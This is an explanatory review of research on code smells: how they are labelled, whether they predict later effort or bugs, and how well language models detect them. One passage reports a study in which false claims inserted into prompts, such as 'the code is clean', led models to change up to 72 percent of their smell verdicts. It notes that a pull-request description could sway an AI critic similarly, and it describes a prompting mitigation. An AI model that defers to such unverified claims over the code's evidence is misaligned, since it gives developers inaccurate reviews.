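Kappa is a reasonable stand-in for *r*, the correlation between two single raters. With a kappa of 0.3, the combined ratings of three people have a reliability of 0.56, and those of twelve people reach 0.84. With a kappa of 0.1, even twelve people reach only 0.57. So a panel of a dozen could label long methods quite dependably, but would be much less reliable for most of the smells that Hozano and colleagues tested. Souza and colleagues also had developers inspect code to produce their labels, using 76 people and 268 candidates.

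Schnappinger and colleagues used a more elaborate kind of pooling. An algorithm estimates the most probable rating for each class, then how often each expert departs from those ratings, gives the less reliable experts less weight, and repeats. This guards against careless raters, but it can also discount an expert who often disagrees with the others and is right. Any pooling hides real divisions of opinion. If half the raters prefer short methods and half prefer long ones, the average matches neither view. Pooled labels also cover only what the researchers chose to show and check. In MLCQ, when the first reviewer missed a smell, nobody looked again, and Madeyski and Lewowski accept that some code labelled as clean may contain smells.

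Comments from real reviews are useful because somebody who knew the project thought each point worth making. For *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022), two researchers read 4,761 comments from OpenStack and Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces, along with the surrounding code and discussion. Their kappa on whether a comment identified a smell was 0.84. An earlier study of OpenStack alone, *Understanding Code Smell Detection via Code Review* (2021), had a kappa of 0.85 and produced 1,174 reviews with smells. But these labels omit problems that the reviewer missed or chose to let pass, perhaps because the deadline was close or the author was new, so a file without comments may still be badly designed.

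Changes that a code author made in response to review comments are a stricter test, because the author had to accept the point too. Zeng and colleagues built SWR-Bench from reviewers' requests that led to a change, and left out pull requests without review comments. This removes many idle remarks, but it also loses sound objections that the author rejected or promised to deal with later, and it keeps changes that the author made only to get the review over with.

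An improvement in the code also doesn't prove that anyone spotted a design problem. Bacchelli (2019) and co-authors studied more than 21,000 reviews in seven Java projects and examined 365 cases in which a code smell became less severe during review. In 95 percent of them, the improvement was a side effect of requests about other matters. For example, a reviewer might ask for a bug fix, and the author might shorten an overlong method while making it. Someone labeling such a case from before-and-after measurements would record a design problem and wrongly credit the reviewer with finding it, while someone labeling it from the comments would record none.

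### How missing labels change a critic's score

Suppose a change has five valid design concerns, but its reviewer raised only two, and those two become the ground truth. A critic that reports all five has a recall of 2/2, or 1. Its precision is only 2/5, or 0.4, because three of its valid findings match no label, and its F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 1 / 1.4, or about 0.57. A critic that reported the two labelled concerns and three false alarms would get the same scores.

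Suppose that a critic may report only two findings, perhaps to spare people's attention, and that it picks them at random from the five. Each labelled concern has a 2/5 chance of being reported, so the expected recall is 0.4. In three changes out of ten, the critic will match neither label and score zero, even though both its findings are valid. A second human reviewer who chose two concerns this way would score the same on average.

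| What the critic reports | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five valid concerns | 0.4 | 1 | 0.57 |
| The two labelled concerns and three false alarms | 0.4 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Two of the five valid concerns, at random (expected values) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Valid concerns that no reviewer raised lower a critic's precision, but they lower its recall only when the critic reports selectively. Recall is therefore more informative than precision for a critic that reports nearly everything it notices. If such a critic still has low recall, missing labels can't be the reason. Either it failed to notice what the reviewer noticed, or the labels include things that few other people would object to. For example, if one of two labels is only the reviewer's personal preference, a critic that reports every valid concern and nothing else has a recall of 0.5.

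Missing labels can also make a critic look worse at finding design problems than bugs when it is equally good at both. Suppose a change has five bugs and five design concerns, and the reviewer raised four of the bugs but only two of the design concerns. Scored against the reviewer's comments, a critic that finds all ten gets an F1 of 0.89 on bugs and 0.57 on design. Its recall is 1 on both, so comparing recall would avoid the mistake in this example. Reviewers probably do raise a larger share of the bugs they notice than of the design concerns, since it is harder to let a known bug pass than an awkward dependency, but the size of that difference is uncertain.

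Researchers can also ask people to judge the findings that match no label, to separate false alarms from valid concerns that nobody had raised. Each finding would need more than one judge, because the developers in Hozano's study often disagreed.

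## Whether flagged design problems cost anything later

When reviewers can't agree on whether a design is bad, researchers can time later changes to the code, count bug reports or check whether later tasks succeed. It is hard to separate the effects of a design problem from those of whatever tends to accompany it, especially length. A long file usually contains more code smells than a short one, but it also takes longer to read and has room for more bugs.

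### Code smells and hours of work

In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues (2013) timed professional developers doing real maintenance work. Four companies had each built the same Java web application from the same specification. The researchers hired six developers for three to four weeks each and asked each to make the same three changes to two of the four versions. The developers changed 298 files, and a plug-in in the code editor recorded how long they spent on each file. Two smell detectors counted 12 kinds of code smell in the code before the work began.

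Before any adjustment, files with Feature Envy or God Class took longer. After Sjøberg and colleagues adjusted for file length, God Class no longer reliably predicted extra time, and Feature Envy barely did (p = 0.041). When they also adjusted for the number of times developers had revised each file, no smell predicted extra time, and Refused Bequest (a class that doesn't need much of what it inherits from another) was associated with less. File length, number of revisions, developer, system and order of the work together explained 58 percent of the variation in time per file, and adding the 12 smells did not increase that share.

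The adjustment for revisions is doubtful. Tangled code may make a developer keep returning to a file, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effort that Sjøberg and colleagues wanted to measure. They treated a high number of revisions as a sign that the developer had done the task badly. They had also asked developers to submit their work at least once a day, so a file that took several days would tend to collect more revisions. Adjusting for length alone is fairer, but the result gives hardly any more support to the idea that smells matter. If none of the 12 smells mattered, at least one would still look as important as Feature Envy about 40 percent of the time.

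This is good evidence that those smells, in those systems, caused little extra work in the short run, but weaker evidence about design problems in general. The systems were small, and these were the first major changes to them, so Sjøberg and colleagues could not rule out effects that appear only after several rounds of maintenance. They also recorded time file by file, so they may have missed extra work that a misplaced method caused in another file. The only duplication they counted was identical code in two branches of the same condition, which is much easier to notice than a second rounding routine in another module.

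The importance of length also doesn't mean that developers should split long files. Two of the four systems had about the same total length, but one's files were on average twice as long. Changing that system took about 17 hours, compared with 28 for the other. Two systems are weak evidence, but Böckeler's limit on file length also backfired.

The later effects of design problems may be easier to see in bugs than in hours of work. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies, reports that code smells in the overall design are more consistently associated with bugs than smells within single methods are. It also reports that smells have an inconsistent effect on measured effort once researchers control for code size and the amount of change.

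### Quality scores, bugs and delays

The largest claims about cost concern a score rather than single smells. Tornhill's company, CodeScene, sells the score, called Code Health, which rates a file from 1 (worst) to 10 based on the number and severity of its smells. In *Code Red*, Tornhill and Borg (2022) applied it to 30,737 files from 39 commercial code bases and followed bug reports and other tasks for 6 to 12 months. They labelled files scoring 8 or above "healthy" and those below 4 "alert".

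| | Healthy | Warning | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 27,352 | 3,035 | 350 |
| Bugs per file | 0.25 | 0.94 | 3.70 |
| Average development time per task, in days | 5.4 | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| Longest development time for a task, in days (average over files) | 10.5 | 23.6 | 90.2 |

On average, alert files therefore had about 15 times as many bugs as healthy ones, and tasks that touched them took 124 percent longer. The differences are less dramatic relative to how much files vary. Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread, was 0.73 for bugs and 0.45 for time, or roughly medium. Multiplying out the table also shows that healthy files contained about 62 percent of all the bugs, because there were so many of them.

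The factor of 15 is per file, and Tornhill and Borg did not adjust it for length. If alert files were ten times as long as healthy ones, they would have only 1.5 times as many bugs per line. Tornhill and Borg did compare the score with file length as an explanation for development time, and the score correlated with time much more closely than lines of code did (−0.58 against 0.13). However, when a developer submitted changes to several files together, they assigned every file the same time. They acknowledge that the cause could also run the other way, because constant bug fixes may make a file messy. Besides the commercial interest, selection is a problem, because the code came from CodeScene's customers and the criteria for choosing them are confidential. Lenarduzzi and colleagues, whom Tornhill and Borg cite, had found no link between the rule violations counted by a different tool, SonarQube,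 and the time taken to resolve tasks.

A later experiment comes closer to holding length constant. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 Python solutions to programming contests, each between 60 and 120 lines long and with at least one smell. Half scored 9 or more on Code Health. Language models then refactored each file, which means improving its structure without changing what it does, and tests checked whether the program still worked.

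Five medium-sized models broke low-scoring files more often than other files, by 8.6 to 15.1 percentage points. Qwen3-Coder, the most reliable of the five, broke 28 percent of the low-scoring files and 19 percent of the others. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 16 percent of the low-scoring files and 13 percent of the others, and the agent Claude Code broke about 5 and 4 percent. Neither Claude system's difference was statistically significant, but Borg and colleagues gave the two systems only 1,000 files and could have missed a small effect.

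Length can't explain much of this gap, so the score evidently captures something that makes code harder for weaker models to change. It still predicts individual failures poorly. Given one refactoring that broke the program and one that didn't, a simple model using the score, the length and the language model's own uncertainty would rank the two correctly only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Part of the gap may also come from the task, since a model asked to tidy messy code has more to change and so more chances to break something. The most common smells were deeply nested or branching code, and because each contest solution is a single file, the experiment couldn't test connections between modules.

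### Maintaining code written with AI help

None of this shows how the code affects developers who later have to work on it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested this in late 2024. One set of developers added a feature to a Java recipe-finding web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to 75 other developers, who extended it without AI.

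Participants who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the others. The 95 percent interval for the difference is wide, from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. The researchers had wanted at least 128 people for this stage, and with 75 they could reliably detect only a fairly large effect (a Cohen's d of about 0.66). About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

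The trial is often relevant to arguments about AI-written code, but it hardly tests whether bad design makes code slower to extend. The two groups inherited code with similar Code Health scores, so a difference in their times could not have shown that the score matters. The first developer's skill had no clear effect. Code from advanced Java programmers took an estimated 28 percent less time to extend than code from beginners, but the interval runs from 58 percent less to 13 percent more. Since the trial couldn't confirm that effect, it probably couldn't have detected a moderate effect of design.

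### When agents build on earlier code

Agents make larger experiments possible because researchers can give the same model the same later task many times and change only the starting code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used tasks from four existing test sets. They deleted the bodies of the relevant functions and had a model rewrite them, keeping only versions that passed the existing tests and didn't already solve the next task. An agent then attempted the next task twice, starting once from the human version and once from the rewritten one.

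Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and test set. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7 on a set of long, professional tasks, where the share it solved fell from 45.2 to 32.0 percent. Averaged over the four models, the drop was about 8 points for refactoring and 4 for bug fixes. The models included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, both from 2025, so newer models may differ.

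Patel and colleagues then looked for the reason in 405 cases where the agent succeeded from only one of the two versions. The agent's changes to how the code checked its input or handled errors mattered, while the complexity and length of the inherited code made almost no difference. For example, an agent's version might quietly substitute a default for a missing value where the human version stopped with an error. Such a change multiplied by 1.83 the odds that only the human version led to success. These are differences in behaviour that the tests missed, so they are closer to bugs than to design problems.

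*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with longer sequences, using 100 chains of three tasks built from the histories of 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), attempted each later task twice, building once on the developers' earlier work and once on their own. Across 1,996 such pairs, their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work.

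In two-thirds of cases, however, the inherited code already failed tests from an earlier task. When it passed them all and the next task was not already solved, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 better) when a task counted as solved only if the earlier tests still passed at the end. Pan and colleagues also compared the agents' earlier changes with the developers' on six properties, including complexity, how many other parts of the program depended on the changes, and whether they touched files that usually change together. None of the six predicted when an agent would fail on its own code and succeed on the developers'.

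This is the strongest evidence here against later harm, but it covers a narrow range. The typical change was 17 lines in one file, the typical project had under 2,000 lines of code, and each chain contained only two later tasks. The analysis of the six properties had only 36 failures, so it could easily have missed a real effect. One case also looks like a design problem. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with a new version of Python. The developer had defined replacements for outdated terms once for the whole module, whereas the agent rewrote only the places inside one function that the task exercised. On a later task, the agent succeeded when it started from the developer's version but failed when it started from its own.

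*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tracks how verbose and eroded code becomes as agents extend their own programs over many steps. It does not show that this decline makes later tasks fail or take longer.

Measures computed by fixed rules have predicted later trouble poorly once researchers account for code length and missed bugs. An AI critic might do better because it can report problems that none of these experiments tested properly, such as a function that is in the wrong module or repeats an existing one, but it might also do no better than a line count.

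### What the duplicated rounding could cost

Even a perfectly accurate warning is only a statement about risk. The online shop's second copy of `round_to_cent` costs nothing until the rounding rule changes. When it does, someone either finds the copy and edits it, or misses it and later has to deal with wrong invoices. The expected cost in hours is:

cost = p × c × [(1 − m) × h + m × L]

Here *p* is the chance that the rule changes while the code is in use, *c* is the number of extra copies, *m* is the chance of missing a copy, *h* is the time it takes to find, edit and test a copy, and *L* is the time it takes to investigate and correct the invoices if someone misses one. Suppose there is one extra copy, *m* is 40 percent, *h* is half an hour and *L* is 20 hours. If the rule changes, the copy adds an average of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.3 hours of work.

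Suppose that removing the duplicate before the merge takes an hour, including another round of review. That is worth doing if the chance of a rule change is above 1/8.3, or about 12 percent. A reviewer who thinks the rule has a 5 percent chance of changing should let the copy pass, since it will add about 25 minutes of work on average, but one who puts the chance at 50 percent should object, since it will add more than four hours. These reviewers agree about the code and disagree only about how likely the tax authority is to change the rule. The term for this chance in Khononov's plug-in is volatility.

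Sjøberg and colleagues' table of earlier research includes a study of two Java projects by Kim and colleagues, in which 36 percent of duplicated code needed consistent changes across copies. As a rough estimate, the shop's duplicate would add about three hours of work at that rate, so removing it would be worthwhile. But a rounding rule set by law may change much less often than ordinary code, and the shop might one day want discounts to round differently, which a shared routine would make harder.

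The chance of missing a copy matters just as much, and it depends on who maintains the code. If an agent searches the whole repository before every change and misses only 5 percent of copies, the figures look quite different:

| Chance that the rule changes | Expected cost if people miss 40% of copies | Expected cost if an agent misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 hours | 0.1 hours |
| 36% | 3.0 hours | 0.5 hours |
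| 50% | 4.2 hours | 0.7 hours |

With the careful agent, spending an hour removing the duplicate no longer saves time overall in any of these cases. Better tools could therefore reduce the extra work that some design problems cause, even if the warnings about them were correct. They could also increase that work if they produce more copies, because *c* would grow.

One outcome can't show whether a design warning was justified. A reviewer who says a rule has a 50 percent chance of changing may have judged well even if it never changes. Researchers would need to check, across many warnings, whether flagged code caused more trouble on average than unflagged code.

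### Following a critic's warnings for a year

To test directly whether flagged design problems cause trouble later, researchers could run an AI critic on every pull request a company merged and store its design warnings without showing them to anyone. If developers saw the warnings, they would fix some of the flagged code or treat it with special care, which would spoil the comparison. A year later, the researchers would compare flagged and unflagged code on how many hours later changes took, how many bugs people traced to it, and how often someone updated one copy of duplicated code but missed another.

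Flagged code would probably be longer and changed more often, so researchers would need to match each flagged piece with an unflagged one of similar length and with a similar history of changes before the merge. Changes after the merge may result from the bad design, and adjusting for them would repeat the mistake in the study of the four Java systems. The researchers should also record time by task as well as by file, because a duplicate or misplaced method often slows work in other files. Finally, they should check whether the critic's warnings predict the same outcomes better than file length alone does.

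The test would need a fairly large company. If 20 percent of unflagged functions and 30 percent of flagged ones needed a bug fix within the year, the researchers would need about 290 functions in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 20 and 25 percent, the researchers would need about 1,100 in each group. Functions from the same team tend to have similar histories, which would increase both sample sizes.

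A quicker version would run the critic on code from a few years ago and compare its warnings with what has happened to that code since. The critic must not have seen the later history, either in the repository or in its training data, so private projects would be safer than well-known public ones.

Neither version would prove that the design caused the trouble, because some parts of a business are complicated, and code for them is likely to be awkward and expensive to change however well someone designs it. The researchers could test whether acting on the warnings saves money by having developers fix a random half of the flagged problems before the merge and leave the rest alone. The fixes would save money overall only if they reduced later costs by more than they cost to make.

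None of the researchers discussed here followed an AI critic's design warnings in this way. Patel and colleagues came closest. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, to label changes in input and error handling, and those labels did predict later failure. A second model gave similar results. But the model compared the behaviour of the agent's code with that of a human version of the same functions, which a critic reviewing a new change would not have. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to May 2026 in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, and still list long-term evidence on maintainability as a research priority.

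## What models find when asked about code smells

A critic's design warnings can predict later trouble only if the critic can recognise design problems. The simplest test is to show a model some code, name a code smell and ask whether the code has it. Models often answer correctly when the evidence is within a single class or method. They do worse when it is in other files, and worse still when nobody tells them what to look for.

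### Nine smells in Java projects

Souza and colleagues ran the broadest test on real code. They picked one candidate for each of nine smells from each of 30 popular Java projects, which left 268 after they removed two duplicates. The candidates came from a dataset they had built earlier with static analysis tools. The 76 raters were final-year computer science students, nearly half of whom had worked in software development for at least a year. After a one-hour lecture on smells, each student rated about ten candidates on a scale from 1 (definitely not a smell) to 5 (definitely a smell). At least two students rated each candidate, and the 157 candidates with an average rating above 3 counted as real smells.

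Four small or fairly old models then judged the same candidates: GPT-5 mini, Llama-3.3, Qwen2.5-Coder and a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1. Each smell had its own prompt, with four questions based on published descriptions. For Large Class, the questions covered whether the class held too much of the program's logic, whether its contents belonged together and whether it used many attributes of other classes. If the smell concerned a single method, the model also saw the class around it. Souza and colleagues compared the answers with those of four static analysis tools, two for each smell.

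Three of the nine smells are new here. A method has Intensive Coupling if it makes heavy use of one or a few other classes, and Dispersed Coupling if it depends lightly on many. Shotgun Surgery means that one change forces many small changes elsewhere. The table gives the highest F1 among the models, the highest among the tools, the F1 of a vote among models and tools, and the F1 of a program that flagged every candidate.

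| Smell | Best model | Best tool | Vote | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Class | 0.89 (Llama-3.3) | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Large Class | 0.88 (Llama-3.3) | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Long Method | 0.87 (GPT-5 mini) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Intensive Coupling | 0.81 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Dispersed Coupling | 0.72 (Llama-3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
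| Feature Envy | 0.71 (Llama-3.3) | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Long Parameter List | 0.67 (Llama-3.3) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Shotgun Surgery | 0.63 (GPT-5 mini) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Refused Bequest | 0.38 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The best model beat the best tool on five smells and lost on four. Several of these differences amount to one or two verdicts, because there were only about 30 candidates per smell. One more correct answer on Refused Bequest would have lifted DeepSeek-R1 from 0.38 to 0.45, level with the best tool. The comparison also favors the models because it picks the best of four for each smell after the results are known. GPT-5 mini did best on Long Method but scored 0.11 on Feature Envy, and a team choosing a critic wouldn't know this in advance.

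F1 is the safest figure to use here because Souza and colleagues seem to have swapped precision and recall in their main results. For Feature Envy they give GPT-5 mini a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.50. There were 16 real cases, so a recall of 0.50 would mean that the model found eight. With a precision of 0.06, it would then have flagged about 130 methods, but there were only 29 candidates. The other way round, the figures make sense: the model flagged two methods, one of them correctly, and so found one real case in 16. F1 comes out the same either way. (One F1 looks wrong for another reason. Souza and colleagues give the tool JSpIRIT 0.63 on Large Class, but its precision and recall work out at 0.73, the figure in the table.)

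Even F1 needs careful interpretation, because more than half of the candidates were real smells and flagging every candidate therefore scores well. The best model clearly beats that baseline only on Data Class and Large Class. The models may still have recognised other smells, since F1 doesn't count sound code that a model correctly leaves unflagged. If precision and recall are indeed swapped, the published figures can be used to calculate how many real smells and how many other candidates each model flagged.

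| Smell and model | Real smells flagged | Other candidates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Data Class, Llama-3.3 | 16 of 17 | 3 of 12 |
| Large Class, Llama-3.3 | 19 of 20 | 4 of 10 |
| Long Method, GPT-5 mini | 20 of 25 | 1 of 5 |
| Intensive Coupling, DeepSeek-R1 | 15 of 19 | 3 of 11 |
| Dispersed Coupling, Llama-3.3 | 14 of 18 | 7 of 12 |
| Feature Envy, Llama-3.3 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 13 |
| Long Parameter List, Llama-3.3 | 14 of 16 | 12 of 14 |
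| Shotgun Surgery, GPT-5 mini | 11 of 16 | 8 of 14 |
| Refused Bequest, DeepSeek-R1 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 20 |

The models could tell real smells from non-smells for Data Class, Large Class, Long Method and Intensive Coupling. For Feature Envy, Llama-3.3 flagged nearly everything, so its respectable F1 is little evidence that it recognized the smell, and the other three models were no better at telling real cases from the rest. For Long Parameter List and Shotgun Surgery, the models with the highest F1 flagged freely. DeepSeek-R1 scored a little lower on both but separated real cases from the rest better, flagging nine of the 16 real cases and only four of the 14 others for each smell, though with such small numbers this could be luck.

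Some of the apparent failures may be due to errors in the labels. Two or three students assigned each label, and developers agree only weakly on smells such as Feature Envy. Many of the non-smells were probably also borderline cases, because a tool had flagged them before the students rejected them.

### What a model has to read

For all four smells that the models handled well, most of the evidence was in the prompt. A model needs only the class or method itself to recognise a Large Class or a Long Method. A Data Class is nearly as easy to recognise, since its methods do little except read and set its fields. The calls that make up Intensive Coupling are in the text of the method.

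Refused Bequest, where a subclass makes too little use of what it inherits, takes more context to judge. A reader has to see the parent class, and ideally the code that uses the subclass. Souza and colleagues give an example from Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically. Its class `LineTransformationOutputStream` extends Java's general class for output streams to process text line by line. The students and the static analysis tools flagged this as a Refused Bequest, but none of the four models did. Extending that general class is the usual way to write a custom stream in Java, so many experienced developers probably wouldn't flag it either.

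Shotgun Surgery requires reading the most code to detect. If the online shop's developers have typed the tax rate into twelve files, each file can look sound on its own. Finding the smell requires searching the whole code base or noticing that past changes to the rate touched all twelve files. The models were given one class at a time. The students were also rating the code of a class, so it is doubtful how well their labels identify this smell.

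Long Parameter List doesn't fit the pattern. The models did poorly on it even though all the evidence is on one line and a method's inputs are easy to count. They seem to have had trouble with how many inputs count as too many. The static analysis tools did too, since one flagged 28 of the 30 candidates and another only six. In one example, the students objected to two methods with four inputs each, but no model flagged either one. The developers in Hozano's study had similarly disagreed about long methods.

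With older models, Sadik and Govind (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM for Code Smells Detection*, found a similar weakness in other programming languages. They wrote a small restaurant program with known smells in Java, JavaScript, Python and C++, and asked GPT-4.0 and DeepSeek-V3 to find and classify the smells. GPT-4.0 found 62 of 102 smells related to size and 58 of 68 that involved excessive dependence between classes. Among 195 "change preventers", the group that includes Shotgun Surgery, it found only five, and DeepSeek-V3 found two. (The published totals don't quite add up, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.)

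GPT-4.0's success with dependence between classes suggests that smells involving several classes aren't necessarily hard to detect. In a message chain, for instance, code reaches one object through a series of others, as in `order.customer.address.city`. The whole chain is visible in one line, and GPT-4.0 found all 21. The 195 change preventers probably include the same few faults many times over, because the program had the same design in all four languages. GPT-4.0 also made no false reports of change preventers, so it may have rarely checked for them. If so, asking about them directly would have helped.

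### Voting

Models and static analysis tools make different mistakes, so Souza and colleagues also tried combining them. Each of the four models and two tools had one vote on a candidate, and three votes flagged it. Voting had a higher F1 than the best single detector on Dispersed Coupling, Large Class and Long Method, tied with it on Data Class and Shotgun Surgery, and did worse on the other four smells. Souza and colleagues report better performance on five of the nine smells, which counts the two ties.

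The paper also credits the vote with the best recall on seven of the nine smells, but that comparison depends on the swapped columns. With the columns corrected, the vote found more real instances than the best single detector for four smells, the same number for one and fewer for four.

Voting works when most detectors are usually right and their errors differ. On Refused Bequest, where no detector performed well, the vote found only three in ten of the real cases. Voting is practical because a team needn't know beforehand which detector suits which smell. However, Souza and colleagues chose the three-vote threshold after trying several on the same candidates, so the vote might do slightly worse on new code.

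### Newer models on the same question

Saher (2026) tested two more capable models, OpenAI's Codex 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in May and June 2026 for a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *AI-Assisted Code Review and Quality Assurance*. Saher chose 264 samples from MLCQ, Madeyski and Lewowski's dataset of Java code labelled by developers. Half of the samples had a code smell.

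| Smell | Codex 5.5: found | Codex 5.5: false alarms | Claude Sonnet 4.6: found | Claude Sonnet 4.6: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob | 14 of 35 | 0 of 29 | 17 of 35 | 0 of 29 |
| Data Class | 25 of 35 | 0 of 29 | 17 of 35 | 3 of 29 |
| Feature Envy | 21 of 33 | 5 of 35 | 28 of 33 | 6 of 35 |
| Long Method | 20 of 29 | 1 of 39 | 24 of 29 | 4 of 39 |

Overall, Codex had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.61, and Claude had 0.87 and 0.65. Both separated smelly from clean code far better than the models in the earlier test. The result on Feature Envy is the most striking, because detecting that smell requires judging where a method belongs. Claude found 85 percent of the real cases and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the others, while Llama-3.3 found 94 percent and wrongly flagged 85 percent.

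Part of this improvement may come from the samples. Saher selected them by hand, and the clean ones may have been easier to recognize as clean than code that a tool had already flagged. The MLCQ labels have also been public since 2020, so the models could have seen them in training. The test covered only four smells, and neither Saher nor Souza and colleagues tested for duplicated code, a common complaint in El Zanaty's OpenStack reviews.

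Both models missed more than half of the Blobs, or Large Classes, although this was one of the easiest smells in the earlier test. They raised no false alarms, so they seem to have applied a stricter standard than the developers. Saher's definition may have contributed to the misses. It described a Blob as far larger than other classes in the system, but the model saw each sample without those other classes.

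The models were poor at judging how serious a smell was. For the smells they correctly found, Codex matched the developers' rating of minor, major or critical 41 percent of the time and Claude 49 percent, while random guessing would match about a third of the time. Codex gave the right rating to only one of the 23 minor smells it found. Products that use the model's own severity rating to filter out trivial findings will therefore often hide or keep the wrong ones.

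Saher also ran SonarQube, a widely used static analysis tool, which found 15 percent of the smells and raised no false alarms. SonarQube's rules don't correspond directly to these smells, so the comparison mainly shows that it checks for other things.

Precision would also fall below 0.93 in an ordinary code base, where much less than half of the code has a given smell. The five detectors that Alkharabsheh and colleagues compared flagged between 1 and 10 percent of classes as God Classes. If 50 of 1,000 pieces of code had a smell and the models' rates stayed the same, Codex would find 30 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 43 of the other 950, so only 41 percent of its findings would be right. Claude would find 33 and wrongly flag about 94, so 26 percent of its findings would be right. A critic that checked every class for nine smells would accumulate false alarms from all nine checks.

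### How the wording of the question changes the answer

Saher first asked an open question about which smells the code contained, but the answers were too vague to score. Later prompts defined the four smells and asked which were present. Saher also summarises a study by Silva and colleagues in which a more detailed prompt raised the F1 score of GPT-3.5, a much older model, by 0.48 to 0.59 on Data Class, though its scores on three other smells stayed below 0.50.

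A false claim in the prompt can also change a model's verdict. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) tested two open-source models on code from MLCQ, first with a neutral request and then with a false claim added. Depending on the version, the claim was that the code was definitely clean, that it followed well-known design principles, or that a static analysis tool had found no problems. In the worst case, the models changed 72 percent of their verdicts, even though the code was the same.

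An author's description of a pull request could mislead a critic in the same way, but the effect could be much weaker. Each misleading prompt also asked the model to answer "none", so the models may have been following an instruction more than deferring to an opinion. An author who writes "small clean-up, no design changes" gives no such instruction.

Fahad and colleagues reduced the share of changed verdicts to as little as 12 percent by changing the prompt. They told the model to treat the user's comment as an unverified claim, list evidence from the code against a checklist, and base the severity on how many signs it had found. This could be an easy safeguard to add. It isn't clear how much the checklist contributed, because the warning about the user's comment might have caused most of the reduction by itself.

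### Cohesion and coupling with fewer hints

A model can learn to match the description of a smell without being able to work out how a program's parts fit together. Saad, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Hierarchical Evaluation of Software Design Capabilities of Large Language Models of Code* by creating their own faults using code from 210 Java projects.

For coupling, they rewrote classes that receive the objects they depend on from outside so that the classes create those objects themselves. In the online shop, an invoice class might accept any tax calculator passed to it. After the rewrite, it would always build one particular calculator, so replacing that calculator would mean editing the invoice class. For cohesion, they took a class whose methods belonged together and added methods from one to nine unrelated classes.

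They then asked about each fault in three ways, with fewer hints each time. The models were three versions of DeepSeek-R1, all much smaller than the full model. The largest got these scores when there was little irrelevant code:

| Task | Coupling | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether two given classes are tightly coupled, or whether two given methods belong together | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Start from one class or method and find all those related to it | 0.74 | 0.65 |
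| Find all the coupled pairs, or sort all the methods into groups, with no starting point | 0.61 | 0.43 |

All of these are F1 scores except the last one for cohesion, which is an adjusted Rand index. That index compares two ways of grouping the same items, with 1 for identical groups and about 0 for chance. Some of the decline comes from the tasks themselves, because a yes-or-no question is easier to guess than a full list of pairs. But a critic reviewing a pull request usually faces something like the third task. Saad and colleagues also cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which ChatGPT, given a generic prompt, identified 15.6 percent of real opportunities to restructure code. It identified 86.7 percent when the prompt named the kind of restructuring and narrowed down the code to search.

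Irrelevant code affected the detection of coupling and cohesion very differently. When Saad and colleagues increased the share of classes unrelated to the coupling fault from 10 to 90 percent of those in the prompt, the largest model's F1 on finding coupled pairs unaided fell from 0.59 to 0.27. For cohesion, its score on the yes-or-no question stayed at 0.83 even with methods from nine unrelated classes. Whether two methods share fields does not depend on what else the class contains. Only sorting the whole class into groups became harder, with the index falling from 0.44 to 0.25.

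The fall in the coupling score exaggerates how much the model's judgement deteriorated. Suppose a prompt contains 20 classes, which form 190 pairs, and a model detects 80 percent of the coupled pairs and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. Its F1 is about 0.73 if nine pairs are coupled but about 0.29 if only one is, because the same rates then produce about four false alarms and at most one correct finding.

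But the models' written reasoning suggests that they also read less carefully. On the tasks with a starting point or a given pair, they usually mentioned more than 90 percent of the classes. When the largest model had to find the pairs without help and 90 percent of the classes were irrelevant, it mentioned only about 61 percent. Saad and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible pairs, which grows much faster than the number of classes. For example, 10 classes make 45 pairs, and 40 make 780. In the reasoning they examined, the models tended to start checking classes one by one but not keep going. A newer model might continue for longer, or an agent could avoid most of the problem by searching for every place where a class creates its own dependencies.

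The experiment also treats every rewritten class as too tightly coupled, although a team may be happy with a fixed tax calculator that it never expects to replace. It therefore tests whether a model can detect a dependency, which is only part of judging whether that dependency is a design problem.

### Tracing a smell through a repository

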